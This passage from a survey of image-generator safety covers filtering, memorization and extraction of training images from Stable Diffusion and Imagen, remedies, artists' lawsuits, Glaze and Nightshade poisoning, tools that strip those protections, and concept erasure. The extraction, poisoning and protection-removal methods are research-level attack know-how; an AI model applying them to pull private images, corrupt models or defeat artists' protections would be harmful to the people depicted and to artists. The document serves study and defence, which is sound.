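The study is limited evidence that filtering fails. Its models were small, with training sets of 2.3 million and 34 million images. Creţu and colleagues expected larger models to be easier to exploit, since more images of children would slip through, which seems likely, but they did not test it. They also acknowledged that glasses are a simpler addition than sexual content, so the real combination may be harder for a model to produce. Finally, they removed only images of children. A developer could remove sexual content as well, or instead, as Stability AI did, though Creţu and colleagues considered it harder to define and therefore harder to detect.

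GLIDE suggests that a sufficiently broad filter can stop ordinary prompts from producing unwanted content, but with drawbacks that few developers would accept. Narrower filters make the content appear less often, including for people who never asked for it. Users cannot turn off a training-data filter as they can a safety checker. Creţu and colleagues also left open whether an imperfect detector could remove enough images to prevent misuse that relies on prompts alone, and suggested finding out which pictures of children matter most.

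OpenAI argued for strict filtering on the grounds that a developer who filters out too much can easily add the missing knowledge back. This undermines filtering for open models, because anyone who downloads one can add that knowledge just as easily. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. Hosted services would normally combine filtering with prompt and output checks, and the researchers left measuring how much filtering adds to those checks for later work.

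## Training images that models reproduce, from late 2022

Filtering the training data removes categories of images, such as nudity or pictures of children, but a model can still reproduce individual photographs that remain, which researchers call memorization. A verbatim copy matches the training image almost pixel for pixel, while a template copy repeats only part of it, such as the background or the layout.

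Removing a picture is a different task from removing a concept. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a copyrighted photograph of a car. Erasing the concept of a car would stop the model from drawing any car, but the developer only wants it to stop reproducing that photograph.

### Why copying minimises the loss

With a finite training set, the best possible noise prediction comes from treating every noisy image as one of the training images plus noise. The estimate of the clean image is then a weighted average of the training images, in which nearer images count for more:

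weight of image i ∝ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the noisy image, xᵢ is a training image and σ² is the variance of the noise (a rescaling of the images is omitted). Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with the values 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.4. With σ² = 1, the estimate is about 0.48, a blend of the two. With σ² = 0.01, near the end of denoising, the estimate is below 0.0001, which is practically a copy of the first image.

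Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a model that reached this optimum would reproduce its training images unless the training set were astronomically large. Real models stop short of it, and how far short depends on the amount of data. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found blatant copies from models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces. A model trained on the full collection of about 30,000 produced similar faces but no exact copies among the closest matches. They also found no significant copying by a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Stable Diffusion did copy training images, even though it had far more training data than any of these models.

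### Searching for copies in Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if it contained an object that appeared identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as cropping. To find such objects, they compared ten networks meant to turn images into vectors that are close together for copies. They tested these networks on ten collections of images, five of which they made themselves, for example by pasting an object from one photograph into another. One of the best was SSCD, a network trained for copy detection, which later studies adopted as the standard measure. Its similarity score is close to 1 for near-identical images.

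*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million LAION images, generated a picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and searched the 12 million for the closest match. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5, and many of these contained copied content. This figure is only a rough guide to how often Stable Diffusion copies, though it is often quoted as the rate. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it missed copies of anything else, including Munch's *The Scream*. On the other hand, not every picture above 0.5 is a copy, and captions taken from the training data may trigger copying more often than the prompts people write.

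None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as its prompt. Certain phrases seemed to cause the copying. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa from LAION about 20% of the time, with a different painting on the wall above it.

Duplication mattered too, since the training images behind the close matches appeared 34.1 times on average in the searched set, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. Somepalli and colleagues didn't think duplication explained all the copying, because their models trained on small sets copied images that probably had no duplicates. They also noted that repeating every image 1,000 times would leave the model unchanged if the number of training updates stayed the same, so duplication matters only when some images repeat much more than others. They suspected that uneven repetition, text captions and long training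 together caused the copying. According to *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), their 2023 follow-up work confirmed that training captions strongly affect how likely a model is to copy.

### The extraction experiments of 2023

In January 2023, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to recover as many training images as possible. They searched for near-duplicates among the 160 million images used to train Stable Diffusion, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.

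Their test for a copy relies on the fact that different starting noise normally gives different pictures. If at least ten of the 500 pictures for one caption were nearly identical to each other, the researchers flagged them as a probable copy. They compared pictures tile by tile and used the worst-matching tile, because whole-picture comparisons treated any two pictures with a grey background as similar. Only then did they check the flagged pictures against the training set. By a strict pixel measure 94 were copies, and inspection by eye added 13. (The paper gives the total as 109, although these add up to 107.)

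Even among the most duplicated images, only about one caption in 3,200 led the model to reproduce a training image. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit reuse. The researchers noted a debate over whether a model that can do this "contains" its training data, a question courts later had to consider.

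The researchers ran the same test on Imagen, Google's larger model, with only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and recovered 23 images. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but part of the gap must come from testing only the most duplicated captions. They also tried to extract the training images least like any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Duplication therefore makes copying more likely but isn't necessary for it. The researchers attributed the difference between the models to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

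They also compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator whose generating network never receives the training images as input. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs. The researchers generated about a million pictures with each model and recovered 232 and 301 training images from two diffusion models, and between 49 and 150 from five GANs. The best diffusion model and the best GAN had equal scores on FID, a measure of image quality, but the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images.

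*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction work depended on prior knowledge, such as known captions or a searchable training set. Without these, an outsider would have found it harder to recognise a copy.

### Why most training images do not come back

Bonnaire and colleagues explained in 2025 why copying is rare even in models large enough to store their training set. They trained small U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. During training, they tracked the quality of the generated images and the share that were copies. They counted an image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest.

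Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training updates, however many images there were. Copies began to appear only after about 300 updates per training image, which is about 300,000 updates for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets good pictures and no copies. This window widens linearly with the size of the dataset, and below roughly 330 images there is no window. The delay in copying remained when every update used the entire training set, so it isn't caused by each image being used less often.

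The optimal prediction has a smooth part, which reflects what faces have in common, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual training images. Neural networks learn smooth functions first, so they learn the shared features before they memorize individual images. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this mathematically for a simplified two-layer network in which only the second layer learns. Its error consists of many independent components, each of which shrinks in proportion to exp(−kλτ), where τ is the training time, k is a constant and λ is an eigenvalue that sets the speed, so the time needed to learn a component is proportional to 1/λ. The values of λ fall into two groups. The large ones do not depend on the number of training images n, so the time to reach good quality stays constant as n grows. The small ones shrink roughly as 1/n when the network has many more parameters than images,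 so the time to memorize grows roughly in proportion to n.

The networks had at most 16 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and did not use captions. The theory also treats all images alike, so it explains why models don't reproduce most training images but not why they reproduce a few. Many of these are probably reproduced because they appear more often in the training data.

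Fine-tuned models seem more likely to reproduce their training images, since people often train LoRAs on a handful of pictures. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* describes a method for recovering training images from fine-tuned models that people had shared online. LoRAs also memorize more as their rank increases, according to research summarised in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

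### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicate images before training. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and trained again. The number of training images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986, and they expected a larger drop for collections like LAION. They also tried differentially private training, which limits each image's influence on the weights and adds noise to mask it. It is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee, but training failed every time, even when the guarantee was very loose.

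Developers who have already trained a model need a fix that takes less compute than retraining. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that a memorized prompt has an unusually strong effect on the noise prediction. In the notation of classifier-free guidance, the size of e(x, c) − e(x) is abnormally large. A memorized prompt leads to the same picture from almost any starting noise, whereas the picture from an ordinary prompt depends heavily on the noise. An operator can measure the prompt's effect to detect memorized prompts and identify the words responsible. Wen and colleagues also proposed adjusting the prompt's embedding until the effect shrinks, or skipping images during training when the effect is abnormally large.

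Somepalli and colleagues suggested adding random tokens to the prompt, and others reduced the model's attention to the words in it. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) compared these remedies with their own, which switches off individual neurons. The table gives median results for prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images verbatim.

| Remedy | Similarity to the training image (SSCD) | Fit to the prompt (CLIP) |
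|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 random token | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 10 random tokens | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted embedding | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Reduced attention | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Neurons switched off | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the remedies work, and except with ten random tokens, they reduce prompt fit by no more than the normal variation between prompts. Adjusting the embedding takes extra memory and computation for every prompt and seed. The larger problem is that anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out these remedies as easily as steering, except for switching off neurons.

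NeMo, a method from Hintersdorf and colleagues, treats the individual outputs of the W_V matrices in cross-attention as neurons. It first records how active each neuron normally is. For a memorized prompt, it switches off the neurons with the most abnormal activity, then gradually adds less abnormal ones until different starting noise no longer leads to similar first predictions. It then switches neurons back on, layer by layer, then one by one, and keeps off only those whose reactivation brings the copying back.

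Switching off a median of four neurons was enough to stop a verbatim copy, and 21 to stop a template copy. For 28 prompts, one neuron was enough, and two neurons accounted for 17% of all the prompts that caused verbatim copies. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 neurons off. Separately, *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) reported that memorization sits in a small set of weights that overlaps heavily across groups of prompts, and that extraction attacks failed once those weights were removed.

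### Whether the pictures are still in the weights

Hintersdorf and colleagues had cautioned that the neurons they identified only trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Kowalczuk and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, then tested whether the modified model could still produce the memorized images. For each image, they searched for a text embedding that would make the model generate it again. They counted an image as still memorized if at least one of ten generated pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.7.

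| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images copied from the original caption | Images copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda (removes the 1% of weights that score highest for memorization) | 0% | 72% |
| ESD (concept erasure) | – | 98% |
| Concept Ablation (concept erasure) | – | 97% |
| SISS (removal of single images) | – | 39% |
| Fine-tuning against the search | – | 2% |

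The search uses the image itself, so it might put the picture into the embedding instead of finding it in the model. To check, the researchers ran the same search on training images that the model had not memorized, and it reproduced at most 2% of them. Reproducing an arbitrary picture took a search more than ten times as long. This is good evidence that the pruned models still held the memorized pictures. It doesn't show that a stranger could extract them, since the search needs the picture to start with.

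For a single image, searches from 100 random starting points all found embeddings that reproduced it, and these were scattered across the whole embedding space. The network's activations differed about as much between embeddings for the same image as between prompts for different images. Pruning the weights that respond to one caption therefore leaves many other embeddings that can still reproduce the image. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda eliminated the copies but badly damaged the model's other abilities.

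ESD and Concept Ablation were designed to remove broad categories, starting from a prompt or variations on it, so their failure here is weaker evidence against concept erasure than it looks. To remove single pictures, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that brought a picture back and trained the model to generate similar but different pictures from them. General quality did not suffer, with FID improving slightly from 14.44 to 13.61. The same procedure failed with a LoRA. The 2% figure is favourable because it comes from the kind of search the model was trained against.

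### Newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 or DeepFloyd IF, whose developers had removed duplicates more carefully. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, had already extracted training images from both, and from Midjourney v4, and found that template copies persist after deduplication. The software probably doesn't detect product pictures as duplicates when they share a background but show different items. Kowalczuk and colleagues later confirmed clear copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0. NeMo reduced the share of images copied from 100% to 6%, but the search brought it back to 100%. Their fine-tuning held it at 6%.

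Methods that reduce copying of training images during generation have continued to improve. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, steer each picture away from the training image and towards a different one that still fits the prompt. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread attention over neighbouring words early in denoising, then double the weight of the prompt's words. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, at the same similarity to the training images (0.2265), their pictures had a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, of 0.2731, against 0.2647 for a method that adjusts the starting noise. Their method also reduced template copies in DeepFloyd IF without further tuning.

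According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is still the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts, and comparable studies of other models are impossible for now. They expect models trained on deduplicated data to copy less.

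## Artists against style imitation, and altered images as protection, from 2022

An image generator can imitate a painter's style without reproducing any of her pictures. Users noticed this within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022. Adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, gave almost any subject a dramatic, polished look. In September, MIT Technology Review reported that his name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on the website Lexica, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso's.

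Prompting with an artist's name works when the training data contains many of the artist's pictures with that name in their captions, as it did for Rutkowski, but it often fails for less famous artists. Imitators of these artists instead downloaded as few as 20 of their pieces and fine-tuned the model on them, which took 18.3 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). In the first well-known case, a Reddit user did this with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave away the resulting model. Websites such as CivitAI soon offered many such models.

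### Why names worked less well in Stable Diffusion 2.0

When version 2.0 came out in November 2022, "Greg Rutkowski" no longer had much effect, and many users assumed that Stability AI had filtered out artists as it had filtered out nudity. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, told The Verge that it had not specifically filtered out artists.

The more likely cause is the new text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, which had evidently learned to turn many artists' names into distinctive vectors, and version 2 replaced it with an encoder trained on other data. This explanation has not been tested in isolation, because the training data changed too. The law firm William Fry, summarising evidence from the Getty case discussed below, says the developers reused none of the earlier model's weights.

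Whatever the cause, the change gave artists little protection. Even when an artist's name no longer works in a prompt, users can still fine-tune a model on the artist's pictures, and in 2023 users shared a LoRA that brought Rutkowski's style back.

### Opting out

Spawning, a company co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, set up a website where artists could search LAION-5B for their work and ask to have it excluded from future training. Stability AI agreed in December 2022 to honour these requests for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning had registered more than 80 million images, most of them through agreements with platforms rather than requests from individual artists.

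OpenAI offered its own form in autumn 2023, when it released DALL·E 3, and set that model to decline requests for the style of a living artist. In 2025, when ChatGPT users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, the company said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed those of studios.

An opt-out applies to particular files, so copies that other people have reposted may stay in the collection. It comes too late for models already trained, and it doesn't bind a private person who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Many artists also object to the principle, since an opt-out treats silence as permission. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, participants worried about scraping without consent or payment, and also about the existence of AI art. One wrote that paying artists and asking permission would remove the problem.

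### What artists say is taken, and what copyright covers

A style takes years to develop, and most independent artists live on commissions, which they attract by posting samples online. Shan and colleagues argued that imitation models make money from that work without the artist being paid, and that their output pushes the artist's own pictures down the search results. Of the artists they surveyed, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security and 88% expected it to discourage students. More than half of those who posted work online had removed some of it or expected to. The researchers recruited through professional networks, with help from artists campaigning on the issue, so these percentages probably overstate how worried artists in general were.

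Copyright protects particular works but generally not the style in which they are made, so a painter may work like Rutkowski as long as she doesn't copy one of his pictures. Defenders of this rule usually argue that artists learn by imitation, and that owning a style could mean owning a genre. A style is also hard to define. According to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026), later work by Somepalli and colleagues describes style through the interaction of colour, texture, shape and other features, and finds that similarity of style can't be reduced to similarity of subject.

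Copyright does not protect an artist's style. Artists argue that this rule arose when imitation took skill and time, and that software changes its effect. Because of the rule, the lawsuits mostly concern the copying of pictures to train models, which copyright does cover.

In the United States the dispute depends on fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found no settled answer as of 5 November 2026. Two California judges ruled for developers of language models in June 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on another company's case summaries, but the court noted that the tool, unlike generative AI, can't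 produce new text.

One of the California rulings could matter to illustrators even though it concerned books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their work, but he added that copying works to train models without permission will often be illegal. A model can flood a market without producing anything that resembles a particular book or picture, so this kind of harm is closer to the artists' complaint about style than ordinary infringement is.

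### Andersen v. Stability AI

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the concept artist Karla Ortiz and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and added Runway that November. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), copyright claims are proceeding against all four companies. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute. These claims relate more closely to style because they concern Midjourney's use of artists' names to promote its product's capabilities.

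The court has not yet decided whether training on the artists' work was lawful. In February 2026 Judge William Orrick postponed the main hearing from November 2026 to February 2027, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these suits, remarked on the slow pace of the first one. On 28 September he postponed the hearing again, to 29 September 2027, when he will consider whether the artists may represent a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, and wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays.

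### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States. The London trial, in June 2025, decided much less than either side had expected. According to Joanna Smith's High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over infringing pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* expresses doubt that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

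Getty's remaining argument was about the model itself. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article, but did not claim that they were a copy of its photographs or stored any.

Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and that a model which "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" is not a copy. The legal blog TechnoLlama quotes expert evidence that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 take up 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is therefore about 64,000 times larger than the weights.

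The ratio shows that the weights can't contain the whole collection. It doesn't rule out that they contain a small number of heavily repeated pictures, and extraction experiments in 2023 had already recovered about a hundred of those from Stable Diffusion. Smith acknowledged that models can memorize, but noted that she had no evidence that this one had memorized any of Getty's works. TechnoLlama agreed with the ruling, arguing that copyright restricts reproduction and that memorizing a work isn't the same as reproducing it. But a week later, in a case about song lyrics, a Munich court held that text an OpenAI model had memorized was a reproduction inside the model.

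Getty did win on trademarks, because some older versions had produced pictures that imitated its watermarks or those of its subsidiary iStock. Smith called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope", according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. The lawyer Iain Connor said in the same report that the decision left the UK without a meaningful verdict on training.

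In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question that no court had considered for an AI model. In her High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she described the question as one on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. She also noted that all the relevant versions had been retired, though this doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded. In 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

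The American suit does address training. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs.

### Glaze

Shan and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, began working with professional artists in September 2022 on Glaze, a tool to protect art without relying on courts or companies. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The changes are hard for a person to see, but a model that trains on the picture learns the wrong style from it.

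This is possible because a model works from features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture, and many tiny changes to the picture can add up to a large change in a feature. Suppose a feature is the sum of all 786,432 pixel values in a 512 by 512 picture, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. Randomly raising or lowering every value by one brightness level, 1/255, typically moves the feature by about 3.5, because the changes mostly cancel. If each change instead goes in the direction that raises the sum, the feature moves by 786,432/255, or about 3,084. Over small distances, real networks behave enough like simple sums for this to work on them too.

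Glaze first picks a target style, such as Cubism, that differs from the artist's own. It uses style-transfer software to make a copy of the artwork in the target style, then searches for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², with visible change ≤ p

Here x is the artwork, Ω(x, T) is the copy in target style T, and Φ is the feature extractor, which in Stable Diffusion is the half of the autoencoder that compresses pictures into latents. A perceptual score estimates how visible the change is, and p caps this score, at 0.05 in the main tests. Because the copy shows the same subject as the original, the search uses the small change it is allowed to shift the style. An imitator who fine-tunes a model on such pictures teaches it to link the artist's name with something closer to Cubism.

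The researchers assumed at first that the artist and the imitator used the same feature extractor, which was reasonable when most imitators used Stable Diffusion, and later tested cases where they didn't. They relied mainly on artists' judgements, since no automatic score settles whether a picture captures someone's style:

| Question put to artists | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the change small enough not to spoil the artwork's value? | 92% said yes |
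| Did Glaze disrupt the imitation? | 93% said yes |
| Did it do so when only a quarter of the artist's online work was protected? | 87.2% said yes |
| Did it do so when the imitator tried to remove the protection? | More than 85% success |

The third result mattered to working artists because they had years of unprotected pictures online. The last result depends on which countermeasures the researchers tried.

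### Protection against personal fine-tuning

DreamBooth, a method Google researchers published in 2022, fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of one person or object and ties them to a rare word. Anti-DreamBooth, by Van Le, Phung and colleagues in 2023, aims to protect people's photographs from it. Glaze moves a picture's features towards a chosen target, whereas Anti-DreamBooth makes the picture hard for the model to learn from. It takes the model's usual training loss, the squared error in the predicted noise, and looks for the change that makes it as large as possible:

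maximise loss(θ*, x + δ), where θ* = the weights after fine-tuning on x + δ, and no pixel changes by more than η

The fine-tuned weights θ* depend on the change δ, so if the tool computed δ against the original model, fine-tuning could adapt to the altered photographs. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a copy of the model for a few steps and adjusting the photographs to raise that copy's loss. When an imitator later trains on the photographs, the model tends to learn the added pattern along with the face, and its pictures of the person come out distorted or covered in artefacts.

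Later tools combine these ideas. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) lists methods that raise the U-Net's loss, pull its predicted noise towards a target, or shift the latent. FastProtect, a newer tool, saves computation by choosing from a few ready-made changes for each picture.

### Nightshade

In October 2023 the Chicago group published Nightshade, which it designed to damage models that train on pictures without permission. It uses much the same optimisation as Glaze, but targets subjects rather than styles. For example, an artist alters a picture of a dog, correctly captioned as a dog, so that the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone requests a dog.

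An attacker can poison a model trained on billions of pictures because the altered pictures only have to outweigh those that carry one particular word, and for most words there are relatively few. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL. Poisoning one concept also worsened the results for related words, and attacks on many concepts at once degraded the model's pictures generally.

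The group did these training runs itself, and a company that recognised the altered pictures could leave them out of its training data. The group would have counted that as a success, since its purpose was to make licensing cheaper than scraping. A tool that removes the alterations is therefore a greater threat to Nightshade than one that only detects them.

### How the protections fared in independent tests

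In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist. People had already downloaded such tools millions of times. The researchers processed the protected pictures with ordinary techniques, such as image upscaling, rather than a specialised attack, and then fine-tuned a model on the results.

Hönig and colleagues' user study compared two imitations of the same artist, one by a model trained on the processed pictures and one by a model trained on unprotected originals. Crowd workers chose which fitted the artist's style better and which looked better. If a protection had no remaining effect, the votes would split about evenly. The researchers concluded that all the existing protections were easy to bypass and gave artists a false sense of security.

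This contradicts the figure of more than 85% in the Glaze evaluation, partly because the Chicago group tested different countermeasures. The judges also differed. Professional artists can spot flaws that crowd workers miss, and several in the Glaze survey doubted that the public would notice them. But an artist's income depends mostly on the public's judgement, so the crowd workers were a fair choice.

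LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, further weakened Nightshade's protection. It detected images altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed much of the alteration. It also worked on images altered by tools that its developers had not used to build it, but it was less effective when the changes were very light.

The Chicago group had already released Glaze 2.1 in June 2024, with changes meant to resist the upscaling attack. Its website warned that a future algorithm might overcome the protection and expose pictures already posted. After LightShed, Shan told MIT Technology Review that the tools still worked as a deterrent. In his view, most artists understood that the tools were temporary, and every obstacle gave companies more reason to deal with artists directly. Deterrence makes sense against a company that scrapes billions of pictures and would have to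 pay to clean each one, but it is weaker against someone who wants to imitate one illustrator and has only 20 files to clean.

### Protections since 2025

*VOID* (2026) presents a new defence and compares it with 24 earlier ones, including Glaze and Nightshade, against ten ways of imitating a face, an object or a style. The tests are much broader than those of 2023, covering both fine-tuning and direct editing of a picture, and they include two newer models built on transformers, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. The protective changes are still computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their effect has to carry over to models with a different design. One measure is FID, where a higher score counts as better protection. A higher score shows that the imitator's pictures got worse, but not necessarily that a customer would fail to recognise the style.

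*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, from November 2026, reports that diffusion models can remove most current protections, and that general-purpose editors such as FLUX.1 can remove several of them with a short prompt. Protections designed for older models also often fail against newer editors. The paper therefore focuses on U-Net models, for which more protection methods are available, and tries to predict how well a given artwork can be protected so that the artist can choose a suitable method.

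### Why a published picture cannot be protected again

An artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture, based on the models and attacks that exist at the time. An imitator can save the file and wait. If a countermeasure appears a year later, it works on every picture already published with that protection. Updating the tool helps only pictures the artist has yet to post, because other people may already have copies of the rest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument in 2021 about Fawkes, an earlier tool from the Chicago group for altering photographs to defeat face recognition.

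The protection fails if any imitation method gets around it, including one invented later. Changing the generator instead, for example by erasing an artist's name from its weights, would avoid this problem, but only the people who control the model can do that, and anyone with a downloaded copy can still fine-tune it on the artist's work. An artist who replaces an old upload with a newly protected version gains some protection against people who haven't yet downloaded the old one.

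## Erasing a concept by fine-tuning, from 2023

Once a generator has learned an artist's style, altering pictures before posting them cannot help the artist, so the generator itself has to change. In March 2023 three research groups published ways to do this, and others followed within the year. Each method fine-tunes a trained model to stop a prompt from producing the images it used to produce.

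### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only a short description of the concept, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". The researchers began by writing down the model they wanted, in which an image becomes less probable the more strongly it shows the concept:

new P(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the probability that the original model generates image x, P(c | x) is the probability that x shows concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two images, a nude with P(c | x) = 0.9 and a landscape with P(c | x) = 0.01. With η = 1, the erased model is 90 times as likely to generate the landscape as the nude.

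A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, so the researchers rewrote the formula in terms of noise predictions. Bayes' rule says that P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c) / P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log new P(x) = log P(x) − η[log P(x | c) − log P(x)] + constant

P(c) disappears into the constant because it is the same for every image. A model's noise prediction gives the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image changes fastest, up to a factor that is the same for every term at a given step. Each log-probability can therefore give way to the matching noise prediction, which leaves a training target:

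target = e(x) − η[e(x, c) − e(x)]

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale, s = −η.

To train towards it, the software keeps one frozen copy of the original model and changes a second copy. For each update, the second copy partly denoises an image for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, with the prompt and without it, and the software combines the two predictions into the target. Finally it adjusts the second copy, whose predictions are written e′, to shrink

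loss = average of ‖e′(x, c) − target‖²

The model supplies its own practice images, so nobody has to collect any. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 updates with one image each.

In the running one-dimensional example, e(x) = 0.2 and e(x, c) = 0.8, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If training reaches the target and leaves the prediction without a prompt at 0.2, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, where the original model gave 4.7. With η = 3, the target is −1.6 and the guided result is −13.3. The fine-tuned model therefore steers away from the concept when the user runs ordinary software with an ordinary prompt.

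### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues offered two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mostly on the words in the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh this way removed his style from images whose prompts named him and changed images for other artists' names little. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net, which contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed traces of his style from images generated in the styles of other painters.

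For nudity, ESD-u's wider effect is an advantage, because many prompts that lead to nude images don't mention nudity. On the sexual prompts of the I2P benchmark, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate. With strength η = 3 for both variants, the figure was 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u.

### Testing ESD on artists, nudity and objects

The researchers tested style removal on the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and on the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, all of which people were reportedly already imitating with Stable Diffusion. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The generated images all came from prompts that named the artist.

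| Further image | Average rating | Rating when the method had removed a different artist |
|---|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 | – |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 | – |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 3.21 | – |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |

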